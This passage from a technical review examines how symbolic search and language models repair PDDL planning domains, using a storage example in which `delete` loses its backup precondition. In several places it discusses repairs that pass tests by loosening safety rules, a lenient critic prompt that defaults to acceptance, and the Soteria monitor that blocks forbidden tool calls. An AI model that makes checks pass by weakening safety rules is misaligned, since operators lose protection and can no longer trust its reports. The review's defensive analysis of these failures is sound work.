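| GLM 5.2, high effort, without the tests | .93 | .83 | .87 | .82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high effort, with the tests | .85 | .83 | .82 | .92 |

The symbolic method keeps searching until no test fails, but passing the tests is weak evidence that the edits are right. The method doesn't use the meanings of the names in the file, so it treats `snapshot` and `detach` as equally good places for `backed-up`. When the correct repair takes more edits than another repair that passes, as with the two backup actions, the method never tries the correct one.

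The language models have the opposite strengths. In the setting with the best F1, GLM 5.2 received only the damaged domain and was prompted to infer from the names what each action was meant to do. The broken storage domain would be an easy case. Its `snapshot` action does nothing, and nothing makes its `backed-up` fact true. A reader who knows what a snapshot is can connect the two without running any plan.

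Since GLM 5.2 never saw the tests in that setting, an average pass rate of .82 is not very surprising. On the Thoughtful domain, which is based on a card game, the pass rate was only .06. A single uncorrected action can cause this if most plans use it. When the models were shown the tests, the best average pass rate rose to .92, but the best F1 fell to .82 and the pass rate on Thoughtful stayed at .06. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher suggest that reasoning over many long plans at once is combinatorial and may overflow the model's context window.

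The language models' failures are easier for a reviewer to deal with, because a failed test shows that work remains. The symbolic method's wrong edits all pass the tests, so the reviewer gets no such warning. Language models can also produce wrong edits that pass, and the published scores don't show how many of the wrong edits from either method loosened a domain.

The scores may also overstate the models' ability. The competition domains are public, so a model may have seen the originals in training and recalled them instead of working out the repair. The researchers say this limits how far the gains will generalise. They also left out one domain, Mprime, because its names are deliberately misleading. The scores may not carry over to a company's own storage domain, which is not in any training set and may have poorly chosen names. But the models are improving quickly. At default effort,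 the best F1 rose from .53 among models released in 2025 to .85 among those released in 2026.

An obvious next step is to have a language model rank the repairs and a symbolic method guarantee that the chosen one passes the tests. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher argue for this combination but have not yet built it.

### Choosing the likely repair

An earlier experiment did combine the two, though on a narrower task. In *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?*, Caglar, Belhaj and colleagues (2023) call an edit *sound* if it achieves the formal aim, such as making a given plan valid. Usually many edits are sound, and a search treats them all as equally good. The researchers therefore used a language model to judge which sound edit was most *likely*, given the old version and the purpose of the change.

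The researchers took solvable problems from five domains and deleted one to four facts from the initial state. In a simplified bartending domain, for example, they deleted the facts that certain containers were clean. Marking those containers as clean again counted as a reasonable repair, but declaring that the drinks were already mixed did not, even though both changes make the problem solvable.

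When the aim was to make a given plan valid, GPT-4 on its own found a sound edit in 493 of 563 cases, but only 264 of those edits (54 percent) were reasonable ones that the researchers would have wanted. When the aim was to make the problem solvable, 136 of 399 sound edits (34 percent) were reasonable. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones would presumably do better. The lower rate is still suggestive, because "make it solvable" is the looser request and the one that refinement prompts often use.

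Caglar and colleagues also had GPT-4 rank possible edits in advance, then used a search to find the best-ranked sound combination. For the task with a given plan, this produced 375 sound repairs, of which 278 were reasonable. The apparent improvement comes from a single travel domain, in which all 207 repairs were reasonable. In the other four domains together, 42 percent were reasonable, compared with 50 percent for GPT-4 alone.

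The experiment provides limited evidence about the backup rule for two reasons. All the edits were to the initial state rather than to actions. The prompts also treated the domain as accurate and asked how the world might reasonably change to suit it, rather than what the domain's author meant to write.

Edits to the initial state still matter, because they offer a fourth way to make the storage plan pass. If the model adds `backed-up` to the problem file, the plan passes without any change to the domain. Mangannavar and colleagues have an agent that looks for missing initial facts. It works backwards from each action's preconditions to the facts that would satisfy them, which in the storage problem leads directly from `delete` to `backed-up`. Their prompt tells the agent to "Only add facts that MUST be true based on the specification". That is a good rule, but the model that applies it is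 also the one tasked with making the plan work.

Bercher and colleagues note in their survey that research on repair has paid little attention to choosing among repairs that all meet the constraints. They warn that making one plan valid may unexpectedly invalidate others, and suggest requiring that repairs only add solutions. This requirement is not enough for a domain with safety preconditions and may even be harmful, because it always allows dropping the backup rule and usually forbids restoring a rule that the model omitted.

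### Rules for accepting a repair

The person who approves a repair needs to see what it loosened and have a reason for each change. They don't need an algorithm for estimating likelihood.

**Compare the new file with the last version that a person approved.** Comparing it only with the previous round can hide a loosening that happened several rounds ago. Since the order of atomic repairs doesn't matter, a script can reduce any number of rounds to one list of differences, as long as the actions and predicates have kept their names. It can then sort them by direction:

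| Edit | Change in what the domain accepts |
|---|---|
| remove a precondition | can only accept more |
| add a precondition | can only accept less |
| add an add effect, or remove a delete effect | more where a later step needs the fact to be true, less where it must be false |
| remove an add effect, or add a delete effect | less where a later step needs the fact to be true, more where it must be false |

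In the storage domain, actions only require `backed-up` to be true, never false, so any edit that makes it true more often loosens the domain. Edits to `detached` are harder to judge because `delete` requires it and `write` forbids it, so making it true more often loosens `delete` but tightens `write`.

The script should also report added initial facts and wider parameter types. Mangannavar and colleagues use another agent to generalise predicate types so that actions work with more kinds of object, and they warn it not to overgeneralise. If the storage domain had a second type for archived backups, and a repair let `delete` take any stored object, the agent could delete the backups even though the list of preconditions had barely changed.

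**Each loosening needs a reason from the source text.** Someone should be able to point to a sentence in the description or the operators' rules that justifies each loosening on the list. "A snapshot creates a current backup" justifies the edit to `snapshot`. No sentence justifies the edit to `detach`. The edit to `delete` would need a sentence saying that volumes without a backup may be deleted. If the text doesn't address this, the reviewer should ask the operators rather than assume that such deletions are allowed.

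The model's own explanation is no substitute for a reason to change the rule. "The plan failed because `delete` required a backup" is true, but it only describes the failed test. Some repair loops don't produce even that. Laule and colleagues tell the model to answer only with PDDL when it repairs an unsolvable file, which makes the output easy to parse but gives a reviewer no explanation to check. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, by contrast, ask for a justification of each edit.

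**Tests that must fail need to be rerun after the repair.** Of the three edits in the table, only the right one produces a domain that rejects the plan `detach`, `delete`. The broken domain also rejects this plan, so a pass before the repair doesn't show that the repair is right.

A correct repair can make the domain accept a negative plan that it used to reject. Suppose `write` also lacks its delete effect. While `snapshot` is broken, the domain rejects the plan `snapshot`, `write`, `detach`, `delete` because no backup appears, which hides the fault in `write`. Correcting `snapshot` makes the domain accept the plan. A loop that then undoes its latest edit would discard the correct repair, so the reviewer should check the state before the unwanted step to find which action left the wrong fact there.

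After the repair, the planner should search again for the shortest plan that solves the original problem, without being given the known-good plan. If the result is shorter than the known-good plan, the reviewer should ask why the missing steps are no longer necessary. Sometimes the operators' plan was longer than it had to be, but in the storage example the missing step is the backup.

If the operators already know which preconditions exist for safety, the loop can reject any repair that removes them. This prevents a repair from deleting the backup rule, but edits that make `backed-up` true still need the same scrutiny, because a false effect on `detach` leaves the rule in the file and lets every volume satisfy it.

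## Adding tests that a permissive domain fails

A domain that accepts every action passes any test suite made up only of plans that ought to work. To catch permissive errors, the suite also needs negative plans. The storage domain needs at least two, both for a volume that starts out present, attached and without a backup:

| Negative plan | Must fail at | What the failure protects |
|---|---|---|
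| `detach`, `delete` | step 2 | a volume that never had a backup |
| `snapshot`, `write`, `detach`, `delete` | step 4 | data written since the last backup |

The first plan is useful even though the second also exposes a `delete` action that lacks the precondition `backed-up`. A language model chooses its own facts when it writes a domain, and it might track unsaved changes instead of backups. `write` would then make a fact `dirty` true, `snapshot` would make it false, and `delete` would require it to be false. This domain rejects the second plan at step 4. It accepts the first because no action in that plan has marked the volume as dirty, even if the volume is full of old data.

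### Why the failing step needs a number

Suppose a test requires only that the plan `detach`, `delete` does not work. A model can pass by making `detach` require a backup, which would also stop anyone from detaching a volume they want to keep but haven't backed up. It can also pass by removing the effect of `delete`, so that the plan runs to the end without reaching its goal.

*Told You That Will Not Work* (Lin et al., 2025) rules out both edits by requiring the named action to be the first one that does not apply. Every step before it must work, so each negative plan contains a small positive test. In the stale-backup plan, a model cannot pass by simply forbidding writes after a snapshot, because the first failure must be at step 4.

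Lin and colleagues assume the step number comes with the plan. It often does in robotics, because a motion planner checks each movement and reports the one the arm cannot make. The storage system completes both negative plans without an error, so the operators have to identify the step themselves. They would choose `delete` in both cases, since detaching a volume or writing to it does no harm.

The number identifies the step that should fail, but not the reason. Removing the add effect `detached` from `detach` also makes `delete` fail at step 2, so a repair method has to consider such edits too.

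### From a negative plan to a repair

The 2025 method extends the group's search for the smallest repair set. It still collects conflicts and looks for a *minimum hitting set*, the smallest set of edits that includes at least one from each conflict.

The new part is how to compute a conflict when a negative plan wrongly succeeds. The method looks at the state just before the named action and goes through every fact:

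- If the action requires the fact and the fact is true, an edit to an earlier action could make it false. It could remove the add effect that made the fact true, or add a delete effect after that point.
- If the action does not require the fact and the fact is false, adding it as a precondition blocks the action.
- If the action does not require the fact and the fact is true, blocking the action takes two edits, a new precondition and a change that makes the fact false. The method lists only the precondition, because any repair of this kind must include it, and leaves the other edit to a later round.

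It then does the same for preconditions that require a fact to be false. For the storage domain without the backup rule, the plan `detach`, `delete` reaches the state {present, detached} just before `delete`, and the conflict contains six edits.

| Edit | Does `detach`, `delete` fail at step 2? | Does `snapshot`, `detach`, `delete` still work? |
|---|---|---|
| `delete` also requires `backed-up` | yes | yes |
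| `detach` no longer adds `detached` | yes | no |
| `detach` also deletes `present` | yes | no |
| `delete` also requires not `present` | yes | no |
| `delete` also requires not `detached` | yes | no |
| `delete` also requires not `backed-up` | no, it needs a second edit | no |

If the negative plan were the only test, five one-edit repairs would pass, and a solver that counts edits would rank them equally. The positive plan rules out the four wrong ones. Negative plans therefore work best alongside positive plans that use the same actions.

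Some edits help only in combination with others, so the method also records conditional conflicts of the form "if the repair includes all of these edits, it must also include one of those". Suppose `delete` has its backup rule but `write` lacks its delete effect. One candidate edit for the stale-backup plan makes `write` delete `present`. But then `detach` fails at step 3, one step too early, so the method treats `snapshot`, `write`, `detach` as a positive plan. Under the new conflict, a repair that makes `write` delete `present` must also include another edit that lets `detach` apply again, such as one that drops `present` from the preconditions of `detach`.

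Every repair that passes all the tests satisfies every conflict, so a minimum hitting set never contains more edits than the smallest successful repair. If the minimum hitting set also passes the tests, it is a smallest successful repair.

If the storage domain has both faults, the two negative plans and the positive plan `snapshot`, `detach`, `delete` leave the two correct edits as the only smallest repair. If the positive plan is `detach`, `snapshot`, `delete` instead, a repair in which `detach` makes the backup stale passes just as the correct edit to `write` does, because the snapshot comes after the detachment and hides the error.

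The method does not stop if no repair exists, which can happen when the tests contradict each other. For example, one operator might list `detach`, `delete` as a good plan for scratch volumes while another forbids it for all volumes. A long run without a result is a reason to check the tests for contradictions.

### How hard the search is

Lin and colleagues prove that deciding whether a repair of at most *k* edits exists is NP-complete, even if all the tests are negative plans. A computer can therefore check a proposed repair quickly, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. The proof is for *grounded* domains, whose actions contain no variables.

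Checking a repair only requires applying the edits and running the plans. To show that finding one is hard, the proof starts from the hitting set problem, which is already known to be hard. Imagine several groups of people and a search for the smallest committee with at least one member from each group. The proof turns each person into a fact and each group into a test of a single action that has no preconditions. In each test, the initial state contains the facts for everyone outside the group, and the action must fail at step 1. The action fails there only if it requires a fact from the group, so the smallest set of new preconditions is also the smallest committee. (This assumes that preconditions can only require facts to be true. Otherwise two contradictory preconditions would block the action in every test.)

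Domains with variables are at least as hard, because grounded domains are a special case of them. They may be harder, since there can be exponentially many ways to fill a new precondition's arguments with the action's parameters. In practice, the method repaired almost all of the test domains within 100 seconds, and many in under 10.

### Results with and without negative plans

The main experiment used 15 benchmark domains. In each, Lin and colleagues picked 20 percent of the actions at random and gave each an error that loosens the domain, such as a deleted precondition. They then made a second random selection of the same size and added errors that tighten the domain. A planner produced the tests by searching for plans that work in the original domain but not in the damaged version, or the other way round. They compared their method with the group's 2023 method, which uses only positive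 plans, and ran both five times per domain.

Averaged over the domains, negative plans raised recall from .26 to .44, while precision slipped from .70 to .67. Recall rose in 14 domains and stayed the same in one. Precision rose in five, stayed the same in three and fell in seven, although the paper's text reports a rise in more than half. These are the seven domains in which it fell:

| Domain | Precision, positive plans only | Precision, both kinds | Recall, positive plans only | Recall, both kinds |
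|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics00 | .80 | .50 | .20 | .25 |
| Logistics98 | .70 | .60 | .35 | .45 |
| Scanalyzer | 1.00 | .70 | .50 | .70 |
| Slitherlink | 1.00 | .50 | .50 | .50 |
| Hiking | .60 | .40 | .15 | .20 |
| Floortile | .80 | .70 | .20 | .35 |
| Thoughtful | .70 | .53 | .14 | .16 |

Lin and colleagues attribute the lower precision to chance, because the solver picks at random among equally small repairs. Chance is probably part of the cause, but negative plans also force the solver to make more edits, and there can be several wrong ways to resolve each new conflict. In Slitherlink, precision halved while recall did not change, so the additional edits were wrong. That domain had four negative plans but only one positive plan to rule out bad repairs.

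The second experiment used three domains with faults made by hand, modelled on problems in robotics. In Blocksworld, a robot hand stacks blocks, and in Gripper, a robot carries balls between rooms.

| Fault | Positive plans only: precision, recall | Both kinds: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: `stack`, `unstack` and `pickup` no longer require `clear` | 0, 0 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Blocksworld: `unstack` no longer requires `handempty`, and `stack` no longer makes it true | .60, .30 | 1.00, 1.00 |
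| Gripper: `pick` no longer requires `free`, and `drop` no longer makes it true | 0, 0 | 1.00, 1.00 |

The fact `clear` means that nothing is on top of a block. Without that precondition, the robot can pick up a block from the middle of a tower, but every correct plan still works. The method that uses only positive plans therefore had no failed tests and proposed no edits. The same happened in Gripper, where `drop` fails to free the hand, but this breaks no correct plan because `pick` no longer requires a free hand. In the second Blocksworld case, the missing effect breaks some correct plans because `pickup` still requires an empty hand. The scores of .60 and .30 are consistent with the method making one edit per run and finding that effect in three of five runs, but never finding the missing precondition.

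The storage domain without its backup rule belongs with the two cases that scored zero. The perfect scores in the last column depend on the test suite containing the right negative plans. The researchers could generate those plans because they had the original domains, and they excluded any benchmark domain that did not yield both positive and negative plans.

### Where negative plans come from

**A reference domain** is the easiest source of negative plans. A script runs plans from the generated domain in the reference domain and records the first step that fails. These failures also lower the HDE score. In real use there is normally no reference domain, but an earlier version of the generated domain that a person approved can partly replace it. That version cannot supply negative plans for rules it already lacked.

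A simulator can identify the failing step without a reference domain. *Optimistic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Using Symbolic Model Estimates* (Sreedharan and Katz, 2023) starts from the most permissive domain possible, in which every action is always applicable and makes every fact true. A *diverse planner*, which returns several plans that use different actions, proposes ten plans at a time, and the simulator runs them. If an action fails, the method adds a precondition to it requiring at least one fact that was false in that state to be true. If an action succeeds, the method corrects its effects. Each failure yields a negative plan with the number of the failing step. Diverse plans help because a planner that returned only the shortest plan would keep testing the same few actions.

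When a person had marked which actions share a template, the method reached the goal in all 15 problems from three planning benchmarks. A standard learning agent that explored at random reached it in four. The method needed between about 600 and 620,000 simulator samples per problem, which is too many to try on live volumes. Sreedharan and Katz explain that this optimistic approach suits a simulator or a setting where mistakes do no lasting damage. Where an invalid plan could be harmful, they point to safe learning methods, which err by being too restrictive rather than too permissive.

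Even in a simulator, the method would not find the backup rule. The simulated storage system does not allow an attached volume to be deleted, so the planner eventually tries `detach`, `delete`. The simulator carries out both steps and deletes the volume. The search stops at the first plan that reaches the goal, so the method accepts this one, even though the operators forbid it. Stopping there also means that the method finds few negative plans for actions that the goal does not involve.

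**Rules written by people** can cover actions that the environment permits. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) starts from policy documents, such as an airline's rules for cancelling reservations. A language model translates the policy into formulas about sequences of tool calls, the operations that an agent can request. People then check the formulas, confirm clause by clause that each enforceable rule about a change of state has at least one, and write any missing formulas by hand. One formula allows a cancellation only after a check has found no flown flights on the same reservation.

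In the same form, the backup rule requires every `delete` to come after a `snapshot` of the same volume, with no `write` to it in between. Volumes that start with a current backup need an exception. Because this version refers only to actions, not to the fact `backed-up`, it catches the stale-backup plan even if the domain does not correctly track which backups are current. The earlier planner search for a deleted volume without a backup could not detect that error.

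*Soteria* checks such formulas against every possible execution of a plan before the agent acts, and a monitor blocks any remaining forbidden calls. In 207 tasks with four language models, no run broke a formula, while the best alternative reached 93 percent conformance. But the paper measures conformance against the formulas, so breaking a rule that the policy never mentions does not count as a violation. If the storage operators consider the backup rule too obvious to write down, formulas drawn from the policy will also omit it.

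### Rules that cover every plan

The volume in the stale-backup plan could receive two writes after the snapshot, or twenty. The backup rule forbids all of these plans, but a test suite can list only some of them. Sheng and Bercher (2026), in *Complexity Results for Fixing Classical Models Using LTL*, therefore replace lists of plans with formulas in *linear temporal logic*, a language for statements about sequences. Two of its operators are enough for the backup rule. G means "at every step from here on", and *a* U *b* means that *b* happens at some point and *a* holds until then. For a single volume, the rule about stale backups is:

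G(write → (G ¬delete ∨ (¬delete U snapshot)))

After any write, no deletion may happen before the next snapshot, and if no snapshot follows, no deletion may happen at all. For a volume that starts without a backup, this restriction on deletion must also hold from the first step.

A rule about states can supply the missing precondition automatically. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (2025) describes how to turn a condition that must always hold into extra preconditions that block any action that would break it. Suppose the system's operators require every volume to be present or backed up at all times. `delete` makes `present` false and leaves `backed-up` unchanged, so the condition holds afterwards only if the volume was already backed up. The method therefore adds the missing precondition, `backed-up`, to `delete`. But the method relies on the domain's effects being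 correct. If `write` doesn't make `backed-up` false, an old backup still satisfies the new precondition.

Bercher and colleagues note that some planners enforce temporal rules by considering only actions that comply with them. This leaves the domain file unchanged, so the rules are lost when someone uses the same file with a different planner.

### Checking a rule with or without a goal

A *model checker* explores the states a system can reach and reports a path to any violation of a given property. Several research groups have translated planning domains into a model checker's input language and left the planning goal open, so that any violation counts. Shrinah and Eder argue in *Goal-constrained Planning Domain Model Verification of Safety Properties* that many of these violations are misleading. In one earlier study, the property was that every plan schedules five activities that produce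 data. The model checker returned a sequence that got stuck after four because the data buffer was full. Since the planner's goal was to schedule five, no planner would have returned that sequence as a plan. Designers who react to such reports may restrict the domain unnecessarily and overlook real errors.

Besides requiring that a violation occur in a plan that reaches the goal, Shrinah and Eder exclude plans that contain a shorter plan for the same goal. They ask the model checker for a sequence that both breaks the property and reaches the goal, and they block all further actions once the goal holds. Their main example is a diver who has to photograph a place in an underwater cave without running out of oxygen:

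| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| no goal | the diver swims in with one tank and cannot get back |
| goal: take the photo | the diver takes the photo but cannot get back |
| goal: take the photo and return to the surface, with further actions allowed | the diver returns, then goes back in and drowns |
| the same goal, with no further actions allowed | no violation found in a complete search |

Shrinah and Eder conclude that the domain is safe for this goal. They call the second result misleading because a proper goal always includes the return to the surface. But the domain allows a goal that asks only for a photo, and a planner given that goal could return a plan that kills the diver. The safety rule is in the goal rather than the domain, so it works only if every future user remembers to include it.

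The objection applies to any domain released for goals that nobody has listed yet. If a sequence of actions leads to a forbidden state, it is a valid plan for a goal that fully describes that state, and every other plan for that goal ends in the same state. A state reported by an open check can therefore be a false alarm only relative to a fixed set of goals. Shrinah and Eder accept this restriction and suggest repeating their check for each goal when there are only a few. For the storage agent, "the volume is gone" is an ordinary goal, so the reviewer needs the open check. Checking with a goal still helps the reviewer decide which violations to fix first.

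Both kinds of check need a fixed set of objects and an initial state, and the number of states grows quickly as objects are added. One storage volume has eight states, but ten volumes together have more than a billion. Shrinah and Eder kept their test models to about a million states to stay within 10 gigabytes of memory.

### Repairing a domain to satisfy a rule

If a check finds a violation, the domain needs a repair that satisfies the rule for all plans. In *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning*, Gigante, Leofante and Micheli (2025) look for changes to a planning problem that give every plan a required property, such as a delivery truck always returning to the depot. According to Sheng and Bercher, the changes may affect the initial state, the goal and the actions' preconditions. Such changes could restore the backup rule but could not give `write` its missing effect.

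Sheng and Bercher allow edits to effects as well and distinguish four kinds of constraint. The table shows how hard it is to decide whether *k* edits are enough, depending on how the constraint describes its sequences.

| Constraint | Explicit list of plans | Pattern with limited length | Any formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive: every sequence with the pattern is a plan | NP | Σ₂ᵖ | PSPACE |
| negative: no sequence with the pattern is a plan | NP | Σ₂ᵖ | PSPACE |
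| existential: some plan has the pattern | NP | NP | PSPACE |
| universal: every plan has the pattern | PSPACE | PSPACE | PSPACE |

All the entries are exact, meaning that each problem is among the hardest in its class. A program can run every plan in an explicit list, but a pattern of limited length may match exponentially many sequences that need checking, which puts the problem in Σ₂ᵖ, a class that is probably harder than NP. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the input size, however long it takes, and planning is among its hardest problems.

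The backup rule is a universal constraint, so it falls in the row that is hardest to compute, however the rule is written. Most of the difficulty comes from checking a domain rather than choosing the edits. The proof uses a case in which no edits are allowed and the pattern matches nothing. The constraint then holds only if the problem has no plan, and determining whether a plan exists is as hard as planning.

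A reviewer might want to compare all the plans of two domains to confirm that a repair removed the forbidden plans and no others, but this is similarly hard to compute. Bercher and colleagues point out that the plans of a classical planning problem form a regular language, a set that a finite-state machine can recognise, and that deciding whether one such language contains another is PSPACE-complete in general. These are worst-case results, and planners solve many large problems despite the same classification. But Sheng and Bercher present proofs rather than a working repair tool, so a reviewer who wants to use such rules today has to check them separately after each repair.

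### What tests and proofs leave open

A repair can satisfy a universal rule by making `delete` impossible. An existential constraint requiring at least one plan to delete a backed-up volume prevents this, as would a positive plan that deletes one.

The formula itself can also be wrong. Sheng and Bercher give an example meant to stop a robot from picking up a second object before it drops the first:

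G(pick → X(¬pick U drop))

X means "at the next step". Read literally, the formula also requires a drop after every pick, so a sequence that ends while the robot is holding something violates it. The example has an empty goal, which makes every executable sequence a plan, so only a domain in which the robot can never pick anything up would satisfy the constraint. An automatic repair could produce such a domain. The storage formula avoids this problem by allowing for the case in which no deletion follows. Before proving a formula, a reviewer should test it on a few plans that ought to work, including some that stop early.

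Tests with only one object can also miss errors. Suppose the model writes that `delete` requires *some* volume to be backed up, rather than the one being deleted. With a single volume the two conditions are the same, so both negative plans give the right result, and so does a complete model check. With volumes A and B, the faulty domain lets the agent take a snapshot of A and then detach and delete B. A third negative plan with these steps, which must fail at the deletion, exposes the error.

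For the intended storage domain, a complete check of one volume from all eight starting states covers every problem. Each precondition and effect refers only to the action's own volume, so any plan for several volumes splits into independent plans for one volume each. The reviewer first has to read the file to confirm that no action depends on another volume, a condition that the faulty `delete` does not meet.

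New actions can introduce errors that neither the tests nor the proof catches. Suppose someone adds a `resize` action that changes a volume's contents but leaves `backed-up` true. The two negative plans still fail where they should, and the temporal formula still holds for every plan because it mentions only `write`. Yet the agent can take a snapshot, resize the volume, detach it and delete it, leaving a backup that doesn't match what was on the disk. For each new action, someone has to decide whether it makes existing backups stale and, if it does, extend the formula and add a negative plan.

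## Reading the domain against its source text

Whether `resize` makes a backup stale depends on what the operators mean by a current backup, so the answer has to come from them or from something they wrote. The domain records only what its author believed, and running the storage system cannot show the answer because the system resizes the volume whether or not the backup becomes stale. The same is true of every rule that the environment does not enforce.

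### Tracing a rule to lines of PDDL

The reviewer should write down the safety rules, like the list of conditions to test, before opening the domain file, because nothing in a faulty file shows that a precondition is missing.

1. Copy out every sentence in the source text that forbids something or allows it only under some condition, and note where it stands.
2. Ask the people who run the system which rules are missing from the list, and put their names beside the ones they add.
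3. Take each rule through all the actions, including those it does not mention, and work out what each action must do, or must not do, to keep the rule intact.
4. Open the domain file and mark the precondition or effect that does this.

The third step needs the most thought. The backup rule mentions only deletion, but the word "backup" brings in `snapshot` and the word "current" brings in `write`. With a second rule added for comparison, the table for the storage domain looks like this:

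| Rule | `snapshot` | `detach` | `write` | `delete` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never delete a volume without a current backup | adds `backed-up` | leaves `backed-up` alone | deletes `backed-up` | requires `backed-up` |
| Never delete a volume that a machine is using | leaves `detached` alone | adds `detached` | leaves `detached` alone | requires `detached` |

If `delete` lacks its precondition or `write` lacks its effect, the reviewer finds no line to mark for the corresponding cell. If `detach` has a false `backed-up` effect, that line contradicts its cell. The reviewer can find all three errors without running a plan.

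The reviewer can also use the table in reverse, to check that every precondition in the file matches a rule or a physical limit of the system. If `snapshot` requires `detached`, the reviewer will find neither a rule nor a limit to justify it, so the precondition is probably a restrictive error.

Some cells raise questions about meaning. Suppose the storage system keeps snapshots on the same disk as the volume, so that deleting the volume destroys them too. The domain then applies the rule correctly, but to a fact that doesn't match what the operators meant by a backup. The test plans would probably still pass, because whoever wrote them likely also assumed that a snapshot counts as a backup.

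A model may also use different facts. The earlier domain tracks unsaved changes with `dirty`. Every cell in its table has an entry, but a volume that has never been backed up is safe only if the problem file lists it as dirty at the start. The table for such a domain also needs a column for the initial state.

### Language models as reviewers

In *TEXT2WORLD*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a language model do something close to this reading while they were building a benchmark of 103 planning domains with English descriptions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote domains from the descriptions, and then people and a language model separately judged whether the results contained semantic errors. The prompt's example of a missing precondition was an action that unlocks a door without requiring a key.

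The model's accuracy was 55.0 percent. It found 45.0 percent of the flawed domains, and when it reported an error it was right 56.2 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa between the model and the people was 0.10, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The paper doesn't name the LLM that reviewed the domains or give the sample size. But its percentages imply that half of the domains were flawed, and they are consistent with a sample of 40. With 40 domains, the model would have flagged 9 of the 20 flawed ones and 7 of the 20 sound ones. It would have approved the other 24, of which 11 were flawed. An approved domain would therefore have had a 46 percent chance of being flawed, compared with 50 percent before the review.

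The source text may be part of the reason. The benchmark's descriptions omit preconditions and effects by design, so a reviewer has to infer a missing rule from general knowledge. Hu and colleagues also found that models write better domains when the description states preconditions and effects explicitly, which would presumably help reviewers too.

Later models did better. *ALPSBench* (Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on actions from eight new hand-written domains. Each question showed the description, the rest of the domain and one action, which was either correct or had a single fault. Asked only whether the action had an error, and given no worked examples, the models flagged 382 of 432 faulty actions and 189 of 648 correct ones. If false alarms at that rate were independent, a correct domain with ten actions would have only about a 3 percent chance of producing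 none.

Omissions were harder to spot than additions:

| Question, without worked examples | Average accuracy of the nine models |
|---|---|
| Does the action contain an added precondition or effect? | 83.0% |
| Is a precondition or effect missing? | 70.5% |
| Which precondition or effect is missing, if any? | 44.5% |
| What is wrong with this action, if anything? | 58.3% |

The bottom row is closest to a real review, in which nobody knows what kind of error to expect. The best model, o4-mini, scored 75 percent on it. But the models had an easier task than a reviewer of a generated domain, because all the other actions were correct and the missing fact was still in the list of predicates. If the model that generated a domain never introduced `backed-up`, the file contains no such hint.

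All nine models came out in 2025 or earlier. The repair scores published in August 2026 rose steeply from one year's models to the next, so current models would probably also be better at review. Repair is a different task, though, so it is unclear how much better they would be.

A model that works inside a refinement loop may also have instructions to be lenient. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* prints the prompt for its critic, which judges problem files rather than domains. If the automatic checks all pass, the critic should "default to acceptance" unless it finds a concrete contradiction or omission. This is a reasonable way to limit false alarms, but passing the checks is not evidence that a rule is correct if none of them can detect an error in it.

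The researchers checked 24 of this critic's verdicts by hand, all from runs with gpt-4.1-mini, and agreed with 13. The critic had accepted three unfaithful files and rejected eight faithful ones. One of the unfaithful files omitted its source text's objective of minimizing a rover's recharges but was otherwise executable. In runs with gpt-5.5 and opus-4.7, the critics accepted 97 to 100 percent of the final files. Those files may well have been better, but the manual audit did not cover them, so a more lenient critic could also explain part of the rise.

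### Correcting a flawed domain and certifying a sound one

High repair scores do not show whether a model can approve a domain. Researchers damage every domain in a repair experiment, so a model that always proposes an edit is not penalized for doing so. On a sound domain, any edit that changes what the domain accepts would be a mistake. A person can also check a repair by inspecting the edit, whereas an approval offers only the claim that the model missed no errors.

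Many studies have this one-sided design. In Guan and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 corrected all 56 factual errors, but people had found the errors for it. *LLMs for AI planning* (Patil, 2024) found that GPT-4 was unreliable and needed considerable manual supervision when it also had to find errors itself.

A team can test its own reviewing model more fairly with several copies of a domain that people have already approved, some unchanged and others each missing one rule. The seven mutants of the storage domain could serve as the altered copies. The model should see each copy in a fresh conversation, with the same prompt and no hint about whether a rule is missing. Its warnings are uninformative if it flags the unchanged copies as often as the mutants. If it passes the copy without the backup rule, its approval of other domains is not evidence that they include rules of that sort.

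A model may be more useful for filling in the table. A person can give it a rule, ask which line in each action encodes that rule, and check the line it names, so a wrong answer is easy to catch. None of the trials above tested this, and the evidence that narrower questions help is mixed. In *ALPSBench*, telling the models to look for a missing element raised their accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 63 percent with the open question to 75 percent. When the models had to name the element themselves, they did better with the open question.

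### Human review and plain-language translations

Most of these studies treat human judgments as the correct answers, so they cannot measure how often people miss something. If the human annotators in the *TEXT2WORLD* trial overlooked a missing precondition, the domain counted as sound, and a model that included the precondition lost a point. The benchmark reports high agreement between its two expert inspectors (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they were judging whether the English descriptions met the annotation standards. *Generating Domain Models for Automated Planning from Natural Language Descriptions*, by Acitelli, Marella and colleagues (2026), used expert evaluators and a model as judges on 30 tasks from the same benchmark and reports coherent domains, though a coherent domain can still lack a rule.

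The timing of the review also matters. *NL2Plan* (Gestrin, Kuhlmann and Seipp, 2024) divides the work into six steps, from listing object types to planning, and allows a person or a model to give feedback at several of them. A reviewer can therefore object before more details are added. But if the planner finds no plan in the last step, a language model revises the domain again. This may change or remove what the reviewer approved, so someone has to read the final version too.

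Operators who do not know PDDL need a translation. *FixMyPlan* (Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu, 2025) proposes using a language model to describe each step of a plan in prose, including the preconditions it met and the effects it had, and then a model to judge whether the story makes sense. The paper reports no results, and its planned experiments use only domains with known faults.

Such a translation should work well for an error that adds something. Any storage operator will object to "Detaching a volume creates a backup of it." An omission is harder to notice. For the plan `detach`, `delete`, a faithful translation of the faulty domain reads: "The agent detaches the volume. The volume is present and detached, so the agent deletes it." Every sentence is correct, but neither the prose nor the PDDL mentions the backup. A fluent model may even make matters worse by adding that the agent "safely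 retires" the volume. Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues describe an earlier set of machine translations from PDDL into English as often wrong about variable names or the domain's meaning.

A script with fixed sentence templates avoids the embellishment, and it can also list what each action ignores:

- `delete` requires that the volume is present and detached.
- `delete` does not check whether the volume is backed up.

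The second sentence states the omission, so an operator can disagree with it. A script can list `backed-up` only if that fact appears somewhere in the domain. If it doesn't, the operator still needs the list of rules from the source text.

### User stories and invariants

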